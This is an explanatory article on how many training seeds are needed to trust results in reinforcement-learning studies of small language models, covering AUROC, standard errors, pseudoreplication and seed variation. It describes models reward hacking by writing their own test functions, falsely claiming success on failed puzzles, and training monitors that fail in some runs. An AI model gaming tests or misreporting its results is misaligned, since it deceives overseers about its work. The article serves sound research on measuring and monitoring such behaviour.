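# Repeating training with several seeds: how many runs it takes to trust monitoring effects and probe AUROC differences

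## What changes when only the random seed changes?

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generators. Programs that train neural networks use these generators to shuffle the training data, sample a language model's answers during training, and set the starting values of new weights. Running the same program on the same data with a different seed produces a different model. The two models are usually similar, but sometimes one learns a behaviour that the other never shows. A researcher who trained only one model cannot tell whether another seed would have produced a similar one.

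This problem matters in practice for AI safety because many experiments compare small language models after reinforcement learning. These models have roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training is called outcome-rewarded if the score depends only on the final result, such as whether code passes its tests. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected output.

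A monitor is any system that flags unwanted behaviour of this kind. It may be a second language model that reads the answers, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the monitored model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes text). The experiment has two arms, one with the monitor and one without, and each training run is one complete execution of the training procedure. If six of ten runs without a monitor end in reward hacking, and three of ten runs with one do, the monitoring effect is a drop of 30 percentage points.

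### Where the seed enters

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for outcome-rewarded training. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers from the model, say eight, and scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of the others. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the prompt. Mendi and Bent (2026) had this problem in *Why2Speak* when they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. On prompts where the model was confidently wrong, every sampled answer made the same choice, so GRPO provided no training signal.

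The seed can change what the model learns by changing which answers it samples. If the model solves a prompt one time in ten, the chance that eight samples contain no correct answer is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. So in about 43 runs out of 100, the model learns nothing from its first attempts at that prompt. In the other 57, training makes correct answers more likely, and the model samples its later answers from the updated weights. The same arithmetic applies to a rare reward hack, which has to appear in some group before training can reinforce it.

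*WinDOM* (2026), a paper on a 4-billion-parameter model that locates items on a computer screen, reports three GRPO runs that differed only in the random seed. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts were drawn from a larger pool, the order of those prompts, and the sampling of answers. All three runs started from byte-identical weights. (Language-model training usually begins from an existing model, so random initialisation matters only where the researchers add new weights.) The runs finished within one percentage point of each other on every benchmark, which shows that changing the seed does not always matter much.

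The paper attributes all of that remaining variation to the seed. That may be slightly too strong, because computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. Nearly all of these differences vanish, but occasionally one changes which word the model picks, which changes the rest of the answer, the reward and then the weights. Two runs with the same seed can therefore diverge, just as runs with different seeds do. Measuring how much of the variation comes from this source would require repeating a run with the same seed.

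A probe's seed typically sets the train/test split, the classifier's starting weights, and the order of the training batches. The starting weights and batch order hardly matter for a linear probe trained to convergence with a penalty on large weights, because there is one best solution and training reaches it from any start. The split still matters, and so does the language model's own training seed, which stays fixed when a researcher retrains the probe ten times on one model.

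Models trained with different seeds can also get similar scores while disagreeing on individual examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, to train Llama3.2-3B on twelve language tasks with ten seeds each. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68.7% and typically varied by about 1.6 points from seed to seed. Yet any two of the ten models gave the same answer on only 86% of the examples, on average.

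### Computing an AUROC by hand

Most papers grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example (say, a reward hack) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance.

AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives two positives the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and three negatives the scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The positive at 0.9 scores higher than all three negatives, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than two of them, so 5 of the 6 pairs are correct and the AUROC is 0.83. If another seed raised the 0.6 to 0.71 and left the other four scores unchanged, the AUROC would rise to 1. Real test sets are bigger and the jumps smaller, but AUROC is calculated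 the same way.

AUROC is useful because it doesn't require choosing a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. It is also informative when positives are rare. In Mendi and Bent's conversation data, speaking up is right in only about 13% of cases, so a policy that always stays silent is about 87% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Mean, standard deviation, standard error

Suppose a procedure has been through *n* training runs with different seeds, and each run has yielded one result, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The result could be an AUROC or a reward-hacking rate. The mean is

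$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

and the sample standard deviation, which measures how far single runs tend to fall from the mean, is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{n-1}}.$$

When only the seed differs between runs, *s* estimates the seed SD. The divisor is *n* − 1 because the runs lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so dividing by *n* would underestimate the spread. Some published figures use *n* anyway. For example, Bui and colleagues report a quantity labelled "VAR", for variance, but their formula gives a standard deviation with divisor *n*. With ten seeds, correcting the divisor raises the SD by only 5%, from 1.58 points (the "about 1.6" above) to 1.67. With three seeds, the increase would be 22%.

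The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean itself, that is, how much the average would move if someone repeated the whole set of *n* runs:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For roughly bell-shaped results, it runs from $\bar{x} - t\,\mathrm{SE}$ to $\bar{x} + t\,\mathrm{SE}$. The multiplier *t* is close to 1.96 when there are many runs and larger when there are few.

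*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared several GRPO configurations for a web-browsing agent with plain supervised training, which succeeded on 49.1% of tasks. The configuration that looked best beat that by 5.1 points on one training seed. Six seeds of the same configuration then averaged 49.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error is 2.5/√6, or 1.0, and the paper's 95% interval runs from 47.7% to 51.7%. That interval uses a multiplier of 1.96, but the multiplier for six runs is 2.57, which widens it to about 47.1% to 52.3%. Both intervals contain the supervised score, so the six runs don't show a clear gain over supervised training.

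The interval of about two points either side is based on the standard error, so it describes uncertainty in the procedure's mean. To predict where the next run will land, use of the standard deviation is appropriate, because it measures how much individual runs vary. The original gain came from a single run at 54.2%, which is less than two standard deviations above the mean and unsurprising as the best result among several configurations.

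Many papers plot the average reward over training with a shaded band of one standard error or standard deviation, which can cause the same confusion. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows examples where the band understates the variation and the average follows a path that no individual run took. If half the runs learn a trick early and half learn it late, the average rises gradually even though the reward in each run jumps suddenly.

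### What counts as one observation

All of these formulas need an *n*, and the most common mistake is to count answers when the claim is about training. Suppose a researcher trains one model with a monitor and one without, collects a thousand answers from each, and finds that the first hacks its reward less often. For a claim about what monitoring does to training, *n* is 1 per arm, because each arm has only one training run. The researcher can use *n* = 1,000 for a claim about these two particular models, as long as the answers are independent. That may be the claim that matters if one of the models is about to go into use.

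Sampling more answers from one model does not reduce the uncertainty due to the seed. At a hacking rate of 50%, a thousand answers give that model's rate with a standard error of 1.6 points, and a hundred thousand reduce the error to 0.16. If another seed would have moved the rate by ten points, neither standard error reflects that. Treating repeated measurements of one model as if they came from separate training runs is what statisticians call pseudoreplication, and it is like testing a drug on one patient and taking that patient's blood pressure a thousand times.

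*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) treats an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each training run as a single draw from its distribution. Comparing two algorithms then means comparing the centres of two distributions that nobody can observe directly. A footnote adds that the seed is not a hyperparameter, so it is not a setting to tune. The footnote responds to a real practice, since Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) had noted in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* that several well-known codebases contained tools to search for the best seed. Unlike a good learning rate, which should help the next person who uses it, a good seed mostly reflects one lucky draw.

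Mendi and Bent rightly checked how much results varied between seeds before drawing conclusions about their models. They trained Qwen3-8B with two objectives, one that rewarded correct decisions and one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's own reasoning. On macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that weights both classes equally, the first reached 0.520, the second 0.549, and the untrained model 0.536. When they repeated training with one objective over several seeds, they found that gaps of this size fell within the variation between runs, so they declined to rank the three models.

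### Ten runs split into two groups of five

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the classic demonstration of seed effects in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They used TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (reward against training time) within each group. The two averages were far apart, and a two-sample t-test gave *t* = −9.09 and *p* = 0.0016, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large when no real difference exists. Published comparisons at the time commonly used three to five runs, and some papers reported only their best two or three.

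All ten runs came from the same procedure, so there was no real difference to find. A valid test would then produce a p-value this low only about once in 600 attempts, so either the split was a rare accident or the test counted the wrong thing.

The *t* and *p* that Henderson and colleagues report seem to be averages over many separate t-tests, not the result of one test that pooled every point on the learning curves. Successive points on a curve come from nearly the same network, so a test that treated thousands of them as independent observations would find significance almost anywhere. Henderson and colleagues describe the figure only as an average t-test over the whole of training. The same *t* and *p* appear in the earlier paper by Islam and colleagues, again as an average, and the code that Islam and colleagues released contains a script that fits the description. It runs a separate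 t-test at each training iteration, then prints the mean of the *t* values and the mean of the p-values. Another result in their paper also suggests averaging, because it pairs *t* = −0.13 with *p* = 0.23, when a single test with a *t* so close to zero would give a *p* of about 0.9.

So the test probably did not pool the points, but an average of p-values is not itself a p-value. A worse fault is that, within each iteration, the script takes the spread of rewards over episodes (single attempts at the task) and uses the number of episodes as its *n*, which is about 25 by the paper's own totals. The calculation uses neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. This is the thousand-answers mistake again, in the experiment that did most to warn people about seeds. With the run as the unit, a test that reshuffles runs between the groups could not have produced 0.0016. Ten runs can be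 split into a first and a second group of five in 252 ways, so the test's smallest two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

The claim that the two groups were statistically different therefore fails, but two averages of five runs from one procedure still landed far apart. That is reason enough to distrust a comparison of five runs against five. The effect did not appear in every case, since Islam and colleagues got a *p* of 0.18 from the same exercise on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

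Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran a cleaner test by comparing two groups of runs of the same code on HalfCheetah, with five seeds per group. They summarized each run by its average reward over the last 100 evaluation episodes. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have unequal spreads, gave *p* = 0.031, a false positive at the usual 5% level. When there is no real difference, this happens in about one in twenty comparisons even if the test's assumptions hold, and somewhat more often in very small samples. The same method applies to language models. Each training run contributes one reward-hacking rate or one AUROC, so an experiment with five runs per arm has *n* = 5 per arm, however many answers went into each figure.

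## How differently do small models trained by reinforcement learning behave from one seed to the next?

Repeated runs of one reinforcement learning procedure usually end with similar task accuracy, but they can differ widely in behaviours that the reward does not measure, such as whether a model admits that its answer is wrong.

Accuracy varied little between runs. The three WinDOM runs finished within one percentage point of each other, and the six runs of the web-browsing agent had a standard deviation (SD) of 2.5 points. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, report a similarly small spread for a harder kind of training, in which an 8-billion-parameter model learns to work through programming tasks in a computer terminal and earns a reward when its code passes the tests. Average scores for three nearly identical runs ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the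 benchmarks that had guided development (SD 0.8 points) and from 26.5% to 28.5% on benchmarks held back until the end (SD 1.0). Besides the seed, the runs differed in the training step at which the team saved the model, and one used a different learning rate. These differences would normally widen the spread, so the SD from seed alone is probably no larger.

Averaging over several benchmarks hides some variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the same three runs scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. Some of that spread is evaluation noise, since two tests of one unchanged model differed by up to 3.7 points on most benchmarks. The small SD also applies only to one stage of training. Later in the main run, the reward collapsed from about 0.51 to 0.13, and the team used a model saved before the collapse.

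Even a rough SD like this one helps in interpreting single-run comparisons. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of training tasks with one run each, and the average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. On the same three benchmarks, the near-identical runs had an SD of about 1.1 points. Eight runs with that SD and no real differences between them would span about three points on average, so the observed span of 7.6 points is good evidence that the source affects the score. But four of the eight sources scored within half a point of each other, and one run each is not enough to rank those four.

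### Twenty retrainings of one small model

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested whether failure disclosure, a behaviour outside the reward, is as consistent across seeds as accuracy. A model discloses failure when it acknowledges that its attempt failed. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines four given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly, so it is clear which attempts failed. In one failed attempt at a target of 10, the model reached −3 and wrote that it had found no exact solution. In another, it claimed success and submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15.

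Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 worked examples, 135 of which ended with an honest report of failure. The resulting model disclosed 67.7% of its failures. They then ran GRPO 20 times from this starting model, for 300 steps each time. At each step, they sampled eight answers to each of four puzzles and rewarded success at the puzzle but not disclosure. All runs used the same settings except for the seed, which changed the order of the puzzles and the sampling of answers.

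Feng and colleagues gave every trained model the same 20 puzzles and sampled 24 answers to each, or 480 answers per run. The solve rate, the share of answers that were correct, ranged from 0.340 to 0.490. The disclosure rate, the share of failed answers that contained an admission, ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. The SD of the disclosure rate was 0.185, 3.9 times the solve rate's SD of 0.047. When they sampled fresh answers from the same 20 models for a later comparison, the SDs were almost the same, at 0.048 for solving and 0.189 for disclosure.

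Ten of the 20 runs disclosed more often than the starting model, and ten disclosed less often. A researcher with a single run could therefore have reported that reinforcement learning makes this model more candid or less candid, depending on the seed. The run's solve rate would not have helped predict which, because the correlation between solve rate and disclosure rate across the runs was about −0.03.

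### How much of the spread is sampling noise?

Each disclosure rate comes from a finite number of answers, so the 20 rates would differ a little even if all 20 models behaved identically. Of the 9,600 test answers, 4,010 were correct and 24 never finished, which leaves about 280 failures per run. At the average disclosure rate of 0.628, the standard error from sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.628 \times 0.372}{280}} \approx 0.029.$$

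Variances add, so the standard deviations should be squared before they are compared. The square of 0.029 is about 2.5% of the square of 0.185, so nearly all of the spread in disclosure reflects real differences between the trained models.

The same calculation for the solve rate, with 480 answers per run, gives a standard error of 0.023, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance between runs. Removing sampling noise from both measures would raise the ratio of the SDs from 3.9 to about 4.4. On a wider set of 100 puzzles, with one answer each, the solve rate had an SD of 0.045 across runs, about what chance alone would produce.

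This calculation treats answers as independent, although they come from only 20 puzzles. Feng and colleagues had also picked puzzles on which the starting model failed and said so, which might have made disclosure look unusually fragile. They checked this on 80 other puzzles, where disclosure rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.88. Those rates are noisier because no run had more than 35 failures to count.

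The detector is a more serious concern. It looks for phrases such as "unable to find" or "closest", so a model that changes its wording can seem to have stopped disclosing. When Feng and colleagues combined all their detectors, including ones that accept paraphrases, the SD fell from 0.185 to 0.113, so part of the original spread came from differences in how models phrase an admission. But 0.113 is still more than twice the SD of the solve rate. How failed answers ended, which was classified separately, also differed widely between runs. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures, and silent endings made up 0% to 51%.

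### Other models, tasks and algorithms

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment in several other settings, including with OLMo-2-1B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid. They also tried PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect.

| Setting | Runs | Disclosure rate, lowest to highest | SD of disclosure | SD of solve rate |
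|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.185 | 0.047 |
| Same, from another starting model | 20 | 0.171–0.895 | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.255 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.349 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.281 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
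| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown with PPO | 8 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.047 | 0.013 |

The small models agree well with one another. At both 7 and 32 billion parameters, disclosure still varies widely across seeds, but so does accuracy, with SDs above ten points. We therefore can't assume that accuracy will be steady in reinforcement learning either. The 32B runs also rule out the possibility that the spread comes from artificially teaching the model to report failure, because they had no such training stage and used a prompt to ask for the reports instead. The detector missed many admissions in this setting, and a correction based on blind reading of the answers moves the disclosure range to 0.173–1.000.

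Disclosure varied much less in absolute terms with PPO, although its SD was still more than three times that of the solve rate. The PPO runs also solved fewer puzzles, about a quarter, and may have learned less, so the smaller variation doesn't show that PPO is the steadier algorithm.

Some model families showed no large spread. Microsoft's Phi-4 disclosed at a uniformly high rate while its accuracy varied considerably, and Google's Gemma-2-2B did not reproduce the broad pattern. But each of these checks had only three runs. If results are bell-shaped with an SD of 0.185, three runs will fall within 0.1 of each other by chance about 8% of the time. The larger Gemma-2-9B did show a large spread, with an SD of 0.221 over three runs, though with a different detector. So the effect is not universal, but three runs per family are too few to tell which families don't show it.

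### What drives the runs apart

Feng and colleagues repeated one run five times with the same seed on one type of GPU to separate the effect of the seed from that of rounding error. All five repeats matched the original bit for bit, in both the training records and the test answers, so the seed and settings together fully determined the result on that system.

They then kept the seed and the data order and changed only how the processor divided its work. A program can process the 32 answers of a training step all at once or in smaller portions called micro-batches, which changes only the rounding in the weight update. Six ways of dividing the work gave these results:

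| Answers per micro-batch | Disclosure rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

These six disclosure rates have an SD of about 0.25, and the solve rates have an SD of about 0.05. Both are close to the SDs across 20 different seeds, given how imprecise an SD from six runs is. A rounding difference can therefore change the results about as much as a new seed. All six runs sampled identical answers in the first step and diverged only after the first weight update.

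Changing the type of processor had a similar effect. With the same seed, a run on Nvidia's B200 ended with a disclosure rate of 0.787 and a run on the H200 with 0.204, at similar solve rates. One run on each cannot show that H200s make models disclose less often. More likely, changing the hardware was equivalent to drawing a new run. A shared seed may therefore match the two arms of an experiment less closely than it seems, because once a monitor alters one weight update, the runs can diverge as these did.

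Runs can diverge partway through training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the weights, optimiser state and random-number generators. They restarted from it ten times, keeping the data order and changing only the randomness in later answers. By step 300, disclosure rates across the ten continuations ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a meaningless sentence rather than an admission. The median SD within a test was 0.10. In the test with the widest range, the solve rate also varied, from 0.46 to 0.72, so that test does not show disclosure varying while accuracy stays stable.

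The main set of 20 runs shows the same pattern. The SD of disclosure was 0.061 at step 15, 0.139 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300, while the average rate fell only slightly. A run's rank at step 150 barely predicted its rank at step 300 (the rank correlation was 0.14). A researcher therefore cannot assume that a result measured halfway through training will hold at the end.

The spread between seeds does not necessarily keep growing as training continues, so a seed SD describes a procedure stopped at a particular step. Three of the small Qwen models trained to step 600 had become very similar because they had almost stopped using the detector's phrases, with rates of 0.039, 0 and 0. Five 7B runs at the same step still ranged from 0 to 0.918.

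### A polite phrase that varies just as much

To test whether admitting failure is unstable because it is delicate to learn, Feng and colleagues replaced it with a trivial behavior. They added the phrase "Thanks for the question." to half of the worked examples, chosen regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. The starting model then used the phrase in 49% of its answers. After reinforcement learning, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs.

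In the second experiment, every prompt ended in either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the worked examples contained the phrase after A and never after B. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150. At step 300, 19 still did, and the other followed it more than 99% of the time. The reward did not depend on the phrase in either experiment, so the stability came from the worked examples that preceded reinforcement learning.

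The way GRPO works may explain this, although the experiment does not prove it. If a model uses a phrase about half the time, a group of eight answers will usually contain some with it and some without. Training slightly reinforces whichever kind happens to be correct more often, and these small changes accumulate. If the prompt determines whether the phrase appears, all eight answers are the same in this respect, so there is no difference to reinforce. On this account, the behaviours likely to drift between seeds are those a model shows only some of the time and that the reward neither requires nor forbids.

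The sentence's meaning seems to matter less, since some meaningless sentences gave steadier results than admissions of failure and others did not. When the model had learned to write a sentence about a copper kettle after failures, results ranged from 0.59 to 0.94 over 20 runs. With "Roses are red, violets are blue." instead, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.91. Two differently worded admissions of failure had standard deviations of 0.141 and 0.229.

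GRPO also systematically discourages disclosure. Whenever a group contains both correct and failed answers, it lowers the probability of the failed ones, including the words in which they admit failure. Feng and colleagues tried shielding those words from the penalty. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, disclosure rose in every pair, by 0.19 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.37. In follow-ups with 15 and 20 pairs on Countdown, the average changes were only 0.05, with intervals that included zero, and 20 pairs on the shortest-path task showed no average change. The pilot alone would have made shielding look like a remedy. Removing the penalty on failed answers altogether did not detectably reduce the spread between runs either, and it lowered accuracy by about six points.

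Feng and colleagues also traced part of the variation to a specific point in the answer. In the worked examples, the report of failure began as a new paragraph. When the researchers stopped the output at the end of a failed attempt and inserted a paragraph break, the models admitted failure more often, and the SD between runs fell from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a note that a checker had found the answer wrong did not reduce the SD further. So in this format the runs differed largely in whether they started the report, and the models did not seem to lack information about the failure. In other answer formats, the weak point was elsewhere.

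### Holding the model near its starting point

If runs drift because nothing holds an unrewarded behaviour in place, a penalty on drifting should bring them closer together. Feng and colleagues call their version reference anchoring. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model, and adds to the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) the term

$$\frac{\beta}{32 \cdot 1024}\sum \left(e^{r} - r - 1\right), \qquad r = \log\frac{p_{\text{start}}}{p_{\text{now}}}.$$

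The sum runs over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers that were wrong but properly formatted. For each token, *p* is the probability that the starting model or the current model assigns to it, and the divisor is the number of answers per step times their maximum length. If the two models give a token the same probability, *r* is 0 and so is the penalty. If the current model has halved the token's probability, *r* is 0.69 and the term in brackets is 0.31. The constant β sets the penalty's strength and was 0.04 in the main experiments. Correct answers carry no penalty, so the model can still change how it solves puzzles when it succeeds.

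Over 20 runs of the 1.5B model, anchoring cut the SD of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089 and the SD of the solve rate from 0.048 to 0.029. It also lowered the average solve rate by six percentage points, with a 97.5% interval of three to nine. Applying the penalty to every answer cut the SD of disclosure further, to 0.069, but lowered the average solve rate by more than eight points. On the shortest-path task, anchoring reduced the SD to about 30% of its former value and lowered the average solve rate by about eight points.

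Anchored runs vary less partly because they learn less. An anchored model at step 300 solved about as many puzzles as an unanchored one at step 150, when the unanchored runs had an SD of only 0.139. Anchoring lowered the SD by 36% in this fairer comparison, and by just over half compared with unanchored runs at step 300. The loss of accuracy and the smaller spread also seem to have the same cause. When Feng and colleagues anchored only the failed reasoning, they got nearly the full reduction in spread and the full loss of accuracy. Anchoring only the few tokens around the report had no detectable effect on either, although so small a penalty may have been too weak.

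The trade-off looked better at 7 billion parameters. Over 19 pairs of runs, the SD of disclosure fell from 0.281 to 0.090, average disclosure rose from 0.32 to 0.80, and the solve rate rose by seven points. After the first eleven pairs, Feng and colleagues fixed the design and ran the other eight, in which the SD also fell. Leaving out a single run could make the result lose statistical significance in either batch alone, but not in the combined set. These runs cover one model on one task, so the gain in solve rate may not carry over to other models or tasks.

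Anchoring also works best when it starts at the beginning of training. Among runs continued from ten states saved during anchored training, those that kept the penalty had less than half the SD of those that dropped it. When Feng and colleagues added the penalty halfway through ordinary training, the spread fell on average, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### When reward hacking begins

The reward neither encourages nor discourages failure disclosure, but it does encourage reward hacking, so one might expect every run to find the hack at a similar point in training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In most runs, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but the model could write that function itself. They defined the onset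 of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited this loophole.

The runs cover 33 recipes, each a combination of model, problem order, learning rate and number of answers per problem. For eight recipes with the 4B model, Deng and colleagues did ten training runs per recipe, each with a different seed. They repeatedly split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the worst recipe.

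That average somewhat understates the error, because one recipe, with a lower learning rate, contributed an error of exactly zero. This is probably because hacking never became dominant in that recipe, so every run was assigned the final step as its onset by convention. The average over the other seven recipes is 27%. Deng and colleagues do not give an SD for single runs, but if onset times were normally distributed, errors of this size between medians of five runs would imply an SD of roughly 40% of the typical onset. For a recipe in which hacking typically takes over at step 100, about a third of runs would then have onsets before step 60 or after step 140. This spread does not include variation from the order of the problems, which each recipe fixes but which varied between runs in the Countdown experiments.

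Differences between recipes can be larger than this noise. Deng and colleagues used a simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began 97% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Smaller differences are harder to establish. When the eight recipes were ranked by the medians of five runs each, the ranking correlated at only 0.67 with the ranking from the other five runs. With five runs per arm, chance alone could easily make a monitor appear to delay hacking by a fifth. Adding runs takes a lot of compute, since one run of the 4B model took about 49 GPU-hours and ten runs of one recipe would take nearly 500.

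A small seed SD in accuracy, which most teams measure anyway, is evidence only that accuracy is repeatable. To trust a result about disclosure or reward hacking, a team has to measure that behaviour in every run and use the SD of that behaviour. Suppose a team trains five models with a monitor and five without, and finds that disclosure differs by 0.10. With the accuracy SD of 0.047 from the main Countdown runs, the standard error of the difference would be 0.047 × √(2/5), or 0.03, and the effect would look like more than three standard errors. With the disclosure SD of 0.185, the standard error is 0.12, and the same effect is less than one standard error.

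## Do the effects of monitoring during training hold up over more seeds?

A monitor used during training changes which answers the model learns from, and how much that helps can depend on the seed. One research group tested monitors on the same small model twice, first with three runs per arm and then with ten. Several monitors seemed to work in the first test, but in the second, the model hacked in most of the monitored runs. But the group also changed the monitors and doubled the length of training, so the extra seeds are only one possible reason for the difference.

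### Three runs per arm

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. The model could also pass by writing its own test function, as in the runs Deng and colleagues collected. An answer counted as a hack if it passed only the model's own tests, and a run counted as hacked once hacks outnumbered correct answers in a training step. Before training, the model tried the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps without a monitor, all three runs counted as hacked, and the models exploited the loophole in about 79% of their test answers.

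The researchers then tried two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracts 3 points from every answer the monitor flags, which cancels the reward for passing. Screening leaves flagged answers out of the weight update, so the model learns nothing from them. One monitor had access to the real tests and flagged every hack. Two others were copies with random errors that lowered their accuracy to 90% and 70%. The realistic monitors were a probe and a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Even with only three runs per arm, the study cost $7,909 in computing and API fees, according to the Manifund crowdfunding page *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*.

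None of the three runs with the probe penalty hacked, compared with one of three with the penalty from the 90%-accurate monitor and two of three when the judge screened answers. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet it appeared to work better than the more accurate monitor. The researchers suggested that it might detect early signs of hacking. But the two penalty arms differ by a single run. If one of the six runs was going to hack under either penalty, one arm had to look worse, so the difference may be due to chance. By the same count, the 70%-accurate monitor also did better than the 90%-accurate one, because only one penalty run in the study ended above 20% hacking.

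The researchers warned that a single run would often have led them to a wrong conclusion. The abstract of *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later version of the work, also names variability across training runs as a challenge.

### Why an average can describe no run at all

By the end of most runs in the 2025 study, either the monitor had almost eliminated hacking or the model was hacking in 40% to 60% of its answers.

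The reward explains how a few early answers can determine whether the model learns to hack. With a 90%-accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.5 points if the monitor flags it and 3.5 if it does not, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An ordinary wrong answer earns 0.5. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so on problems the model cannot solve, hacking still has a slightly higher average reward than an ordinary wrong answer. In the run that hacked, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50 and training reinforced them. As hacks became more common, so did missed hacks, and by about step 100 they made up a fifth of all answers. If the monitor had caught those first few, the model might not have learned to hack.

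The average hacking rate for this arm was 15%. Only one of the three runs hacked, so its rate was probably about 45% and the other two were close to zero. The monitor seems to work completely in some runs and fail badly in others, rather than reliably cutting hacking from 79% to 15% as the average alone might suggest. This matters because a team that can detect hacking afterwards could train several models and keep one that doesn't hack, which would be impossible if every model hacked 15% of the time.

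*hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in generated code, shows the same split in ten runs at each of two settings of a parameter λ. It gives each run's pass rate on the visible tests and on all tests. A large gap between the two means the code mostly worked only on the visible tests. With λ at 0, seven runs hacked and had gaps of 0.88 to 0.98, two collapsed and solved nothing, and one did not hack and had a gap of 0.08. The mean gap is 0.67 and the SD is 0.45. No run came within 0.2 of that mean, and the mean plus one SD is 1.12, which is above the maximum possible gap of 1.

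### Counting runs

When each run either hacks or does not, a count is a better summary. Suppose that every run has the same chance *q* of hacking, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all stay clean is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An exact 95% interval for *q*, also known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, extends up to the value at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.025, \qquad q = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

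The upper limit is 71% for three clean runs and 31% for ten. Three clean runs under the probe penalty are therefore compatible with a procedure that hacks more often than not. The usual formula for an interval around a mean would have given an interval from 0% to 0%, because three rates of 0% have a standard deviation of zero.

These are the exact intervals for the main counts from the 2025 study and from its successor, which used ten seeds:

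| Arm | Runs that hacked | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, no monitor | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| 2025, probe penalty | 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| 2025, 90%-accurate monitor, penalty | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
| 2025, judge screening | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| 2026, no monitor, hard problems | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 2026, no monitor, easy problems | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
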